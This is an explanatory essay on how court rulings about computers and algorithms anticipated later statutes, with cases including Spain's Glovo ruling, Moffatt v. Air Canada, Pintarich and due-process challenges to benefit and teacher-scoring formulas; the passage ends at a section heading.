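# How well court rulings on algorithms anticipated later statutes

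## What it means for a court to anticipate a statute

A court anticipates a statute when it states a rule for a dispute over a computer or algorithm and a legislature later enacts much the same rule. Since about 1970, courts have decided disputes over computers and algorithms that bill customers, score borrowers, set welfare benefits, inform criminal sentences and select people for inspection. Legislatures have since written statutes on many of the same matters, including data protection, credit and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI) laws. How often courts anticipated these statutes bears on whether a society can leave a new technology to its courts for some years or needs legislation early.

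### How courts and legislatures make rules

A court makes a rule while settling one dispute. The judges publish their reasons, and later courts follow those reasons in cases with similar facts. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a higher court's reasoning binds the courts below it. Civil-law countries such as Spain and France rely more on written codes, but their highest courts still guide the lower ones. Judge-made doctrine means any rule that a court states in deciding a case, whether the judges draw it from earlier judgments or from their reading of a broad text such as a constitution or a data protection law.

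Judges can make rules only when someone sues, they decide only what the parties put to them, and they mostly judge conduct that has already taken place. A statute applies to everyone within its terms and normally governs only future conduct. A legislature can also set up institutions and procedures to enforce it. France's data protection law of 1978 is an early example. Its final text, in the French Senate's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), set up a supervisory commission of seventeen members, required private organisations to declare automated processing of personal data before starting it, and required the commission to report every year to the President and Parliament. A judge hearing one citizen's complaint could have ordered one defendant to stop or to pay, but could not have founded a commission. A legislature can also choose the company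 size or the date at which a duty begins, while a court would struggle to justify an exact number from the facts of a single case.

### Terms for the technology

A rule-based system is a program that applies steps and weights written by people, such as payroll software that pays time and a half after forty hours. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a spam filter trained on messages that users marked as junk. A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to do something. For example, a credit score estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Both rule-based systems and learned models can produce risk scores.

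An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer makes, or in practice settles, without real human judgment. Examples include an online lender's website refusing an application within seconds and a bank clerk signing whatever refusal appears on the screen. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) interpreted the phrase "based solely on automated processing" in EU law as covering even a decision formally made by a person, if nobody actively assessed the computer's result before adopting it.

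### Five outcomes and four questions

Once a court has stated a rule, or had the chance to state one, a later statute can relate to it in five ways.

| Outcome | What the later statute does |
|---|---|
| Codified | Adopts the court's principle, and the legislative record or close wording shows the link |
| Extended | Keeps the court's principle and adds duties that the court did not state |
| Overridden | Rejects or reverses the court's rule |
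| Converged | Resembles the court's rule, with no evidence that the drafters drew on it |
| Missed | Deals with a problem that was present in the courts' cases or period and that the courts left alone |

Either an inquiry or a statute can bring a missed problem to light. The labels apply to individual rules, so a single statute can have more than one. The distinction between codified and converged rules matters most for judging the courts. Judges contributed directly to a statute that codified their rule. If the rules only converged, the judges still saw the problem correctly, but the legislature may have reached the same answer without them.

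Which label fits depends on whether the ruling or the statute came first, how closely their content matches (the same duty, on the same people, in the same circumstances), whether the legislative record (preambles, committee reports, debates) cites the ruling, and what technology the court assumed. The assumed technology affects how durable the ruling is. An order to disclose a formula makes sense when the formula fits on a page, but less sense when the system is a learned model with no short formula to disclose.

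### The Glovo ruling and Spain's Rider Law

Glovo runs an app through which couriers collect and deliver orders. The Spanish Supreme Court's *Ruling No. 805/2020* (2020) concerned a courier who signed up in September 2015 as a self-employed contractor. He booked time slots and marked himself as available on his phone, and an algorithm assigned him orders so as to minimise total cost. Glovo scored him out of 5, based on customers' ratings, his efficiency in recent orders and his work during the busiest hours. It deducted 0.3 points each time a courier was unavailable in a booked slot without good cause, and couriers with higher scores had first access to orders. When he fell ill in October 2017, his score dropped from 4.8 to 1 within three days. It was back at 5 four days later, but he did no work for Glovo from November onwards. He sued for dismissal, arguing that he had been an employee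 all along.

A Madrid labour court and the Madrid High Court both held that the Glovo courier was self-employed. Because the High Court of Asturias had found another Glovo courier to be an employee, he could appeal to the Supreme Court, which hears appeals over conflicting judgments in order to unify the law. He chose his hours, could refuse an order halfway through without penalty, used his own motorcycle and phone, and was liable to customers for lost goods. On 25 September 2020 the Supreme Court nevertheless found that he was an employee. The judges considered his freedom to choose hours largely theoretical, because a courier who avoided the busy periods lost points and with them future work. Glovo also tracked couriers by GPS, set all the prices and owned the platform, which the judges considered the essential asset of the business, far more important than a motorcycle. The courier's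 dismissal claims still failed, because his appeal cited no conflicting judgment on that point.

The Spanish government opened talks with unions and employers' organisations on 28 October 2020, about a month after the ruling, and reached an agreement with them the following March. This led to the Rider Law, a decree-law issued on 11 May 2021, seven and a half months after the ruling (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Real Decreto-ley 9/2021*, 2021). An ordinary statute, Law 12/2021, included the same two changes that September (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2021).

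One of the two changes is a presumption of employment for people who deliver goods for a company that organises, directs or controls the work through algorithmic management on a digital platform, even indirectly or implicitly. This puts the court's finding into statute. The judges had weighed the indicators for and against employment in one courier's case, whereas later couriers are presumed to be employees unless the company proves otherwise. The government maintained, though, that the measure left the legal definition of employment unchanged.

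The other change has no counterpart in the ruling. Companies must inform works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, of the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm or AI system that affects decisions on working conditions, hiring or keeping a job. The courier's case was about his employment status, and the court ordered no such disclosure. The duty to inform is in the general part of the Workers' Statute on works councils, so it applies to a supermarket that schedules shifts by software as well as to Glovo.

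The legislative record leaves little doubt that the decree-law drew on ruling 805/2020. In the preamble, the government cited the ruling by number, wrote that the presumption incorporates the Supreme Court's criteria, and described the measure as moving the case law into statute. It said it was not leaving the matter to judges because workers' protection should not depend on whether authorities or courts happened to act. It justified the disclosure duty by arguing that the presumption depends on the real nature of the relationship, which nobody can establish without verifiable information about how the platform runs. It is harder to say whether Spain would have legislated without the ruling, since the government also pointed to wider litigation and to fair competition between platforms and traditional firms.

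The court described a scoring system with three factors and a fixed deduction, which looks much like a rule-based system. Its reasoning would apply equally to a score produced by a learned model, because the judges asked how the score affected the courier's choices. They also drew on a February 1986 judgment about messengers who had to telephone the company before ten each morning for the day's jobs, under threat of a penalty, so a doctrine developed for telephone dispatch carried over to an app. The duty to disclose "parameters, rules and instructions" may adapt less well to new technology. It fits a points system, but a learned model can have millions of numerical parameters, from which a works council would learn very little.

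The presumption therefore counts as codified and the disclosure duty as extended. Spain is an unusually clean case, because the drafters named their source.

### Statutes that came before the rulings

Statutes often come before court rulings on algorithms. Article 2 of the French law of 1978 barred courts from basing any decision that assessed human behaviour on an automated profile of the person. It also barred public bodies and private companies from using such a profile as the sole basis for such a decision. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when someone relied on its results against them.

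*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the origins of France's data protection law. A press report had revealed a government plan, SAFARI, to link the state's files on citizens through a single identifier, and the scandal led to the law. The government's bill limited automated decisions only in courts and public administration, and Parliament widened it to private actors. The parliamentary report referred to "crime coefficients" in the United States and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". Automated decisions of this kind were still a long way off in France, so the law is a rare case of legislators acting before both the courts and the technology.

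The European Union took up the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which required member states to give people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. The European Commission worried that people would lose any influence over decisions about them, and that officials would defer to a machine whose output looked objective. Its first draft was a general prohibition, which the European Parliament and the governments in the Council reworked into a right with exceptions. Article 15 covered only decisions based on data intended to evaluate someone's personal aspects, such as creditworthiness or performance at work, a condition its successor dropped.

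That successor is Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which sets the EU's rules on personal data and replaced the 1995 Directive. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed their position for negotiations on amending the GDPR, so the changes were not yet law.

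Many well-known European rulings on algorithms interpret this older text. When the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 on credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, it was interpreting Article 22, and Italy's highest administrative court drew on the same article for its principles on automated public decisions. Such rulings can still anticipate a later statute, and for Europe the main candidate is the AI Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes it as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The EU published the act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and its rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027 for listed uses and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The SCHUFA ruling thus came after the GDPR and before the AI Act, so whether a ruling came first depends on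 the statute it is compared with.

### Which problems reach a court

Litigated cases are an unrepresentative sample of the problems that algorithms cause. People sue when they know that a system has harmed them, when the loss justifies the expense and when they can find a lawyer. An applicant may never learn that a hidden score pushed them to the bottom of the pile. Small losses spread over many people produce few lawsuits, and companies often settle strong claims before a judge can state a rule. Public bodies also affect which cases reach court. In the preamble to the Rider Law, the Spanish government traced a large share of the courier judgments to the work of its labour inspectorate. A country with similar couriers but a weaker inspectorate might have had far fewer rulings.

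The same filter can affect statutes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* found that the high-risk uses listed in the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act seemed to follow uses that had already come before courts and regulators, including university admissions, recruitment, gig work, welfare benefits and credit checks. But the list left out others they had examined, such as recommender systems, behavioural advertising and tax authorities' fraud detection. If drafters choose their subjects partly from past disputes, a close match between rulings and statutes will overstate the courts' foresight, because neither group has looked at the problems that nobody litigated. A search that begins with judgments will not find those problems, so a researcher has to begin with a statute or a public inquiry and check whether judges had already met the problem.

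## Who answers for what a machine does

The oldest rule judges made about computers is that whoever uses one is responsible for its output. Billing errors reached the courts early, since a borrower with a receipt can see that the computer is wrong. Judges and legislators have since applied the rule to insurance policies, electronic contracts, chatbots and AI. Courts have found it much harder to decide when a program's maker, rather than its user, must pay for the harm it causes.

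### Early computer errors

Chandler (1977), in *Computer Transactions*, collected the first cases, several of them against Ford Motor Credit, which financed car purchases. In a 1967 Georgia case, the company's computer reported that a customer, Hitchcock, had fallen behind on her payments. She showed the agent who came to repossess her car two money-order receipts and a copy of a cashier's cheque. The accounting department had apparently never entered the payments. The agent told his superiors, who ordered him to take the car anyway. The Georgia Court of Appeals upheld a jury's award of exemplary damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim.

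Kentucky's highest court reasoned the same way in *Ford Motor Credit Co. v. Swarens* (1969). The company had repossessed the car of a customer who was up to date with his payments and had already shown its collectors his cancelled cheques, and it blamed the computer. The judges answered that people feed data into a computer and people interpret what comes out. In a passage that Chandler quotes, they added that "trust in the infallibility of a computer is hardly a defense" when the company had had such obvious and repeated chances to avoid the error. They upheld punitive damages. Because Ford's staff had ignored evidence of the mistake, the ruling left open how a court should treat a company that trusts its computer without any warning of one.

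Also in 1969, an insurer's computer made a mistake in the customer's favour. Alfred Bockhorst, a Kansas driver, had let his car insurance lapse that August. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October he had an accident in which a pedestrian died. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame, and went to tell him about the accident. Dame collected the cheque at about one that afternoon and sent it to the regional office without mentioning the accident or the time. The following Monday he told a claims adjuster, and the warning was passed on to the head of the division that processed premiums. According to testimony, the payment was by then in the computer and nobody could remove it. The computer reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, before the accident. State Farm posted the reinstatement on 10 October and did not tell Bockhorst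 until 18 November that it would not cover him.

Under Kansas law, a party gives up a right only if it does so intentionally and with full knowledge of the facts. State Farm argued that the division issuing the policy had learned of the accident too late, and that "the inexorable processes of a computer" could not amount to an intention. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit rejected both arguments in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972). Several employees had known the facts by 6 October, and one part of a company must answer for what another part knows. The reinstatement was also avoidable, since State Farm conceded that the cheque would never have gone into the computer if Dame had reported the accident. The judges wrote that "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," reasoning that a computer works only on the information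 and directions that people give it.

This reasoning suits a rule-based system. Nobody writes out the steps of a learned model, so a court might struggle to find the employee whose oversight produced a particular answer. The judges also reasoned that a company is equally responsible for its mistakes when a machine does the processing, and this argument depends less on the technology.

Users were not liable for every fault, however. In 1973 the Tenth Circuit excused a bank that had missed the deadline for returning two cheques because its new computer had broken down. A statute allowed for emergencies, and the bank had posted the cheques by other means and worked to repair the machine. The same year, a federal judge in Illinois allowed a school district to sue a data-processing firm with which it had no contract. The firm had known that the district would rely on its figures for an appraisal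 of a school building, but the figures contained errors. As a result, the district had under-insured the building, which then burned down. In the early judgments, courts treated a computer's output as the act of whoever used it, but most still considered whether that user's staff had been careless or had ignored what they knew.

Errors could also breach constitutional rights. When an Ohio gas company's faulty computerised accounts led it to cut off customers automatically, the Sixth Circuit ruled in 1973 that the customers were entitled, at a minimum, to human intervention before losing their supply.

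### Air Canada's chatbot

Half a century later a Canadian tribunal applied the principle to a chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website. The website's chatbot replied that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page on which the airline ruled out applications after the journey. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two one-way flights and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

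In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada was as responsible for its replies as for any static page, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

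Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, presents the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada defended itself poorly, though. It had an employee argue the case, told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and relied on tariff terms that it never produced. A company that produced a clear disclaimer might have done better. Tribunal member Rivers did not know whether the chatbot followed a script or used a learned model, and his reasoning did not depend on it. The ruling is a small-claims decision and does not bind the courts.

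### Electronic agents and the autonomy defence

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999) dealt with the argument that State Farm lost in 1972. It is a model statute from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for the states to adopt, and every state except New York has enacted it. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person's review. Such a program can form a binding contract with a person, or with another such program even if nobody knew what the programs were doing. In the official comments, the commissioners explained that the intention a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. They described an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience, and they expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

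Congress followed with the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) in 2000. Under the act, no one can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Congress did not say when an action is attributable, so that question remained with state law and the courts.

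Both statutes are best described as having converged with *Bockhorst*, which they match closely. Their drafters aimed to remove doubts about electronic commerce, and neither text refers to the early computer cases. The uniform act also covers keying errors, which those judges did not have to consider. A person who makes such an error while dealing with a program can avoid its effect if the program gave no chance to correct it and the person reports it promptly and takes no benefit from it.

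California addressed harm more generally in AB 316, signed in October 2025 and effective from January 2026. Under it, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend itself in a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This is close to the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. The company may still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A claimant who sues for negligence must therefore still prove that the company failed to take reasonable care.

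AB 316 goes further than the early cases by covering the developer as well as the user. Judging by its wording, it too reached the judges' principle independently. *Moffatt* was well publicised, but the statute's text does not follow it, and a Canadian tribunal's decision had no authority in California. The practical effect may be modest, because judges had shown little sympathy since the 1960s for arguments that blamed the machine, but the statute saves claimants the cost of arguing the point again.

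### Pintarich and the Australian reform

An Australian court reached the opposite result in 2018, in a case with similar facts to Bockhorst's. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including about 335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer who dealt with the request, spoke to both men and then keyed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter dated 8 December. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of 839,115.43 dollars by 30 January 2015. It described this "payout figure" as including estimated interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The office later told him that it had issued the letter in error, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest.

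Celantano had not read the letter before it went out. He testified that it should not have included the sentence on interest, and that he had made no decision about the interest because he thought he lacked the authority. His authority did in fact cover the amount.

The three Federal Court of Australia judges who heard *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) agreed that the letter, on its natural reading, settled the whole debt, but Pintarich lost by two to one. The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision to cancel interest requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it outwardly. Celantano had reached a conclusion about the date of payment but not about the interest. The majority took this test from a 1999 case about a refugee tribunal, in which a member had made up his mind and the dispute was over when his signed decision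 became final. They accepted that the test might not suit every issue.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that whether there was a decision depended on whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, had the authority and had deliberately produced a letter in response to the taxpayer's request. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets back a faulty version and signs it unread. He noted that a court order is still a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended. He also pointed out that the bank might have lent money it would otherwise have kept, and he doubted the majority's belief that such cases would be rare.

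Kerr's wider concern was automation. Government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, with people involved only if someone sought a review. "The legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static", he wrote. He cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a computer program's decisions count as the agency's.

Kansas law also required an intention, but the Tenth Circuit found one in State Farm's act of issuing the policy, while the Australian majority looked for it in the officer's own thinking. Part of the difference may be that State Farm was a private company free to waive its own rights, whereas Celantano was exercising a power that Parliament had limited to certain circumstances. Even so, the Australian test let an agency disown a letter that an ordinary reader would have relied on. It may also mean that people affected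 by a fully automated decision have no decision in law to challenge. The majority did not have to rule on that situation, since a person had produced the letter. *Deliberation and automation*, a peer-reviewed article on the case, argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision" in Australia's main statute on judicial review.

The High Court refused to hear Pintarich's appeal on 17 October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018), so the majority's test stands. Since then drafters have mostly dealt with the problem one statute at a time. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) requires express legislative authority for a system that itself makes administrative decisions. The Office's further guidance (2026) warns that Senate committees will look closely at provisions that automate discretionary or evaluative decisions. *Australian bill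 proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*, from the news digest FeedBagel, describes a disability insurance bill that would allow automation even where the law requires someone to form "a state of mind". Such wording would remove the obstacle that defeated Pintarich, at least within that scheme.

A general law has been slower to arrive. In 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that raised welfare debts automatically, called for a consistent legal framework for automated decision-making (Attorney-General's Department, *Use of automated decision-making by government*). The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 it again listed the framework among its AI priorities (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating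 the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026).

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions, let people oversee and override high-risk ones, and offer a fast right to review. She pointed to aged care, where an algorithm's funding decisions were final for most of a year and staff had no power to correct them. The government was unlikely to support the bill and was still consulting on its own version, according to a news report reproduced as Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

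A 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act requires organisations and agencies, from 10 December 2026, to describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. LSJ (2026), a lawyers' journal, reported that the privacy regulator was preparing guidance on such transparency. This general duty to disclose does not settle whether an automated output counts as a decision. A right of review depends on that question, which divided the judges in *Pintarich*, so a general framework would have to resolve it.

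### Whether software is a product

An injured person may prefer to sue the company that made the program. Product liability can make this easier, because the claimant often has to prove a defect rather than carelessness. But it applies only to products, and for decades courts did not settle whether software is one.

Early disputes with computer suppliers mostly depended on contracts. In one case that Chandler describes, a supplier had promised an accurate inventory system but limited its liability to the contract price, and a New Jersey federal court enforced the limit. In another, a supplier of programs argued that it sold services, not results, but lost because its system produced almost no savings. The customers in these cases were businesses that had lost money and could sue on the promises made to them. The question of what counts as a product became more pressing in cases where people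 without a contract had died.

The closest early cases concerned paper charts that Jeppesen, an American company, made from government data for pilots landing by instruments. In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a finding that one of these charts was defective. Jeppesen had drawn the views from above and from the side at different scales but made the scales look the same, and an airliner had crashed near Las Vegas. The Second Circuit agreed in 1983 that mass-produced charts are products, and in 1985 the Ninth Circuit held Jeppesen liable for a chart even though the government had supplied the landing procedure.

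In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product subject to strict liability, partly because such liability might discourage authors and publishers. Two people had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia to choose which wild mushrooms to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The judges distinguished flight charts as technical tools, more like a compass than a book about how to use one. They added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might belong with the charts. The remark was not binding because the case did not involve software.

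Nearly thirty years later, the Third Circuit considered a risk score. New Jersey judges used the Public Safety Assessment, a tool from the Arnold Foundation, when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It uses nine factors to estimate whether a person will miss court dates or commit new crimes. June Rodgers sued after a man whom a court had released a few days earlier killed her son. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that the assessment was not a product because it was not distributed commercially and because state product liability law did not cover the information and guidance it gave judges. The court designated the opinion non-precedential, which limited its influence on later cases.

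The claim against Character Technologies, which runs a platform of chatbot characters, came closer to the *Winter* remark. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life in February 2024 after becoming intensely attached to one of the platform's chatbots. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) recounts that she sued the company and Google for negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, among other claims. She argued that the chatbot's humanlike design and lack of safeguards had contributed to his decline.

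In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expression within it. This follows the distinction in *Winter* between an instrument and its contents. That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because its replies come from the same design that the claimant calls defective. Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that the claimant's allegations were true. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her ruling. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan places the suit among the first major batch of injury claims over general-purpose models, and would rely mainly on negligence to govern them.

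The European Union settled by legislation whether software is a product. Its 1985 directive on product liability covered "all movables", which left software in doubt. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces it for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, defines software as a product, whether supplied on a device or through the cloud. In the preamble, the legislators gave legal certainty as their reason and treated developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. Courts assessing a defect must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. Judges may also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof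 excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. None of the American rulings gave claimants as much help with evidence.

The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also does not treat information as a product, which is consistent with a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, though the preamble does not cite it. In that case, an Austrian newspaper column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, and the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The directive does treat software as a product. European courts had left that question open for almost forty years, so software counts as a problem they missed. National courts will still have to decide whether a chatbot's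 harmful reply is a defect in software or just bad information.

The comparable proposal in the United States is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for defective design or inadequate warnings, among other grounds. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Without a federal rule, liability depends on state law, so a tool that a court in Florida treats as a product might not be one in New Jersey.

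## Fair notice and secret formulas in American public decisions

An American claimant can also invoke the Constitution when a government uses a faulty program. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid federal and state authorities to take life, liberty or property without due process of law, which usually requires fair notice and a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an agency must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court set out the test that judges still use to decide how much procedure is due. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and what those safeguards would cost the government. Neither case involved an algorithm, but lawyers have since relied on both to challenge formulas that cut benefits or led to people losing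 their jobs.

### Cuts without reasons

Idaho pays for home care for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities through Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people on low incomes. To set each person's yearly budget, an assessor visits, ticks boxes on a form of about six pages and enters the answers into a program, which starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, Winmill gives the example of a woman whose 2011–12 calculation began at $24,476.75. The program subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living arrangements.

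Idaho's health department sent notices of reduced budgets on 1 July 2011. Courthouse News Service reported that the starting sum had fallen from $54,965 to $24,476. In the ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint*, the claimants alleged cuts of as much as 42% and complained that the department itself called its methods "secrets". The notices included copies of the assessor's form, but people could not tell from them why their budgets had fallen. Federal judge B. Lynn Winmill blocked the cuts, and the Ninth Circuit agreed with him in 2015. According to Willamette Law Online's summary of the appeal, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the federal Medicaid statute requires a notice to give the reasons for the intended action.

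In 2016 Winmill turned from the notices to the formula. The department had built it from 3,512 records of past recipients, of which its statistical software could use only 733. Many of the others were plainly wrong or incomplete, including one that showed a budget of $24 million. The department's staff estimated that the tool gave between 10% and 15% of people too little. Staff had raised 62% of disputed budgets when they were allowed to reconsider them, but the department had since abolished that step. It also knew that it should recalculate the tool every year but had not. A manager testified that lawyers had advised the department to stop testing during the lawsuit.

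People who wanted to appeal had little help. Nearly 39% had no legal guardian, and the department did not pay anyone to prepare their cases. A hearing officer could send a case back but could not raise a budget. The department also barred claimants from using the assessment booklet as evidence because the booklet's publisher held the copyright. Winmill applied the *Mathews* test and found that the risk of error outweighed the publisher's interest, which a protective order could safeguard.

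He held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property. He gave the department 90 days to submit plans to improve and regularly test the tool, allow challenges to the booklet, define the "health and safety" standard used in appeals, and find every claimant a competent representative. Under a partial settlement, the public gained the right to inspect and copy the budget formulas. But eight years later Idaho still had no fair replacement, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

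*K.W.* lasted long enough for the judge to inspect the tool in detail, using thousands of pages of evidence that the claimants' lawyers had filed. By 2016 they had spent four years on the case, and he awarded them about $400,000 in interim fees.

Arkansas lost on much narrower grounds. Its Department of Human Services had relied on nurses to judge how many hours of home care a disabled or frail elderly person needed. In January 2016 it switched to an algorithm, Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts people into categories. Almost half of the recipients lost services after the switch, according to a later federal appeals opinion available on Justia. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the state had given inadequate notice of the change. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), the ruling protected more than 7,000 people.

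Seven recipients sued separately in state court in January 2017. They alleged that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. They argued under the state's rule-making procedure, not constitutional due process, that the department had published too little about the algorithm before adopting it. A trial judge temporarily protected the seven, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order later that year. In May 2018 the judge barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the method properly, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

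The department then issued a new rule. Disabled recipients told legislators that the algorithm had left them with too few hours of care, but a subcommittee approved the rule without objection. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* reported that the approval let the state resume using the algorithm in a programme serving about 8,800 people. The rule took effect on 1 October 2018, and the trial judge lifted his ban. Womack (2019), in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, dismissed the state's appeal because nothing remained to decide.

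The *Ledgerwood* claimants therefore won time and a public debate, but the court did not rule on whether the hours were enough or the formula was accurate. In January 2019 the state began using a different assessment tool, and recipients sued again, this time over due process. According to Justia's *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie* (2022), the Eighth Circuit allowed the suit to proceed.

### Scores that nobody could check

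The next challenge concerned teachers' jobs. From 2011 Houston's school district rated many teachers by a "value-added" score, which compared the growth in their students' test results with the state average. SAS, a software company, calculated the scores with a program that it kept secret from the district and the teachers. In some years the scores counted for half of a teacher's appraisal. The district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it could refuse to renew a contract because of low scores. Education Week (2017) reported that the teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

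In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in 2017, the school district admitted that it never checked teachers' value-added scores and that no teacher could reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, even with much greater access to the code. Correcting one score meant paying to run the whole analysis again, which could change everybody else's. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith compared the scores to drug tests. In 1982 the Fifth Circuit had overturned the dismissal of two air traffic controllers because the laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so they could not run their own tests. Smith thought the teachers had an even stronger case, since a drug test detects a physical substance by an accepted method, while experts still disputed whether value-added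 scores measured good teaching.

He rejected the argument that SAS's trade secrets settled the matter. Due process did not entitle the teachers to see the code, but the code's secrecy did not allow the district to violate their rights. The proper remedy, he wrote, was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". Under this reasoning, a government could buy a secret formula but could not dismiss people based on it if they had no other way to check the result.

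Smith dismissed the teachers' other constitutional claims, including that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational way of judging teachers. A government may use an imprecise measure as long as it has some plausible connection to a legitimate aim, and the teachers' own expert had accepted that the scores correlated with effectiveness, defined as raising test results. So beyond protecting teachers from scores that nobody could verify, the Constitution offered them little protection from a poor model.

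The ruling was also provisional. Smith had denied the district's request to decide the case without a trial, and the parties settled that October, so he never ordered a final remedy. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals over value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards. The district had already dropped its SAS contract in 2016.

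### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

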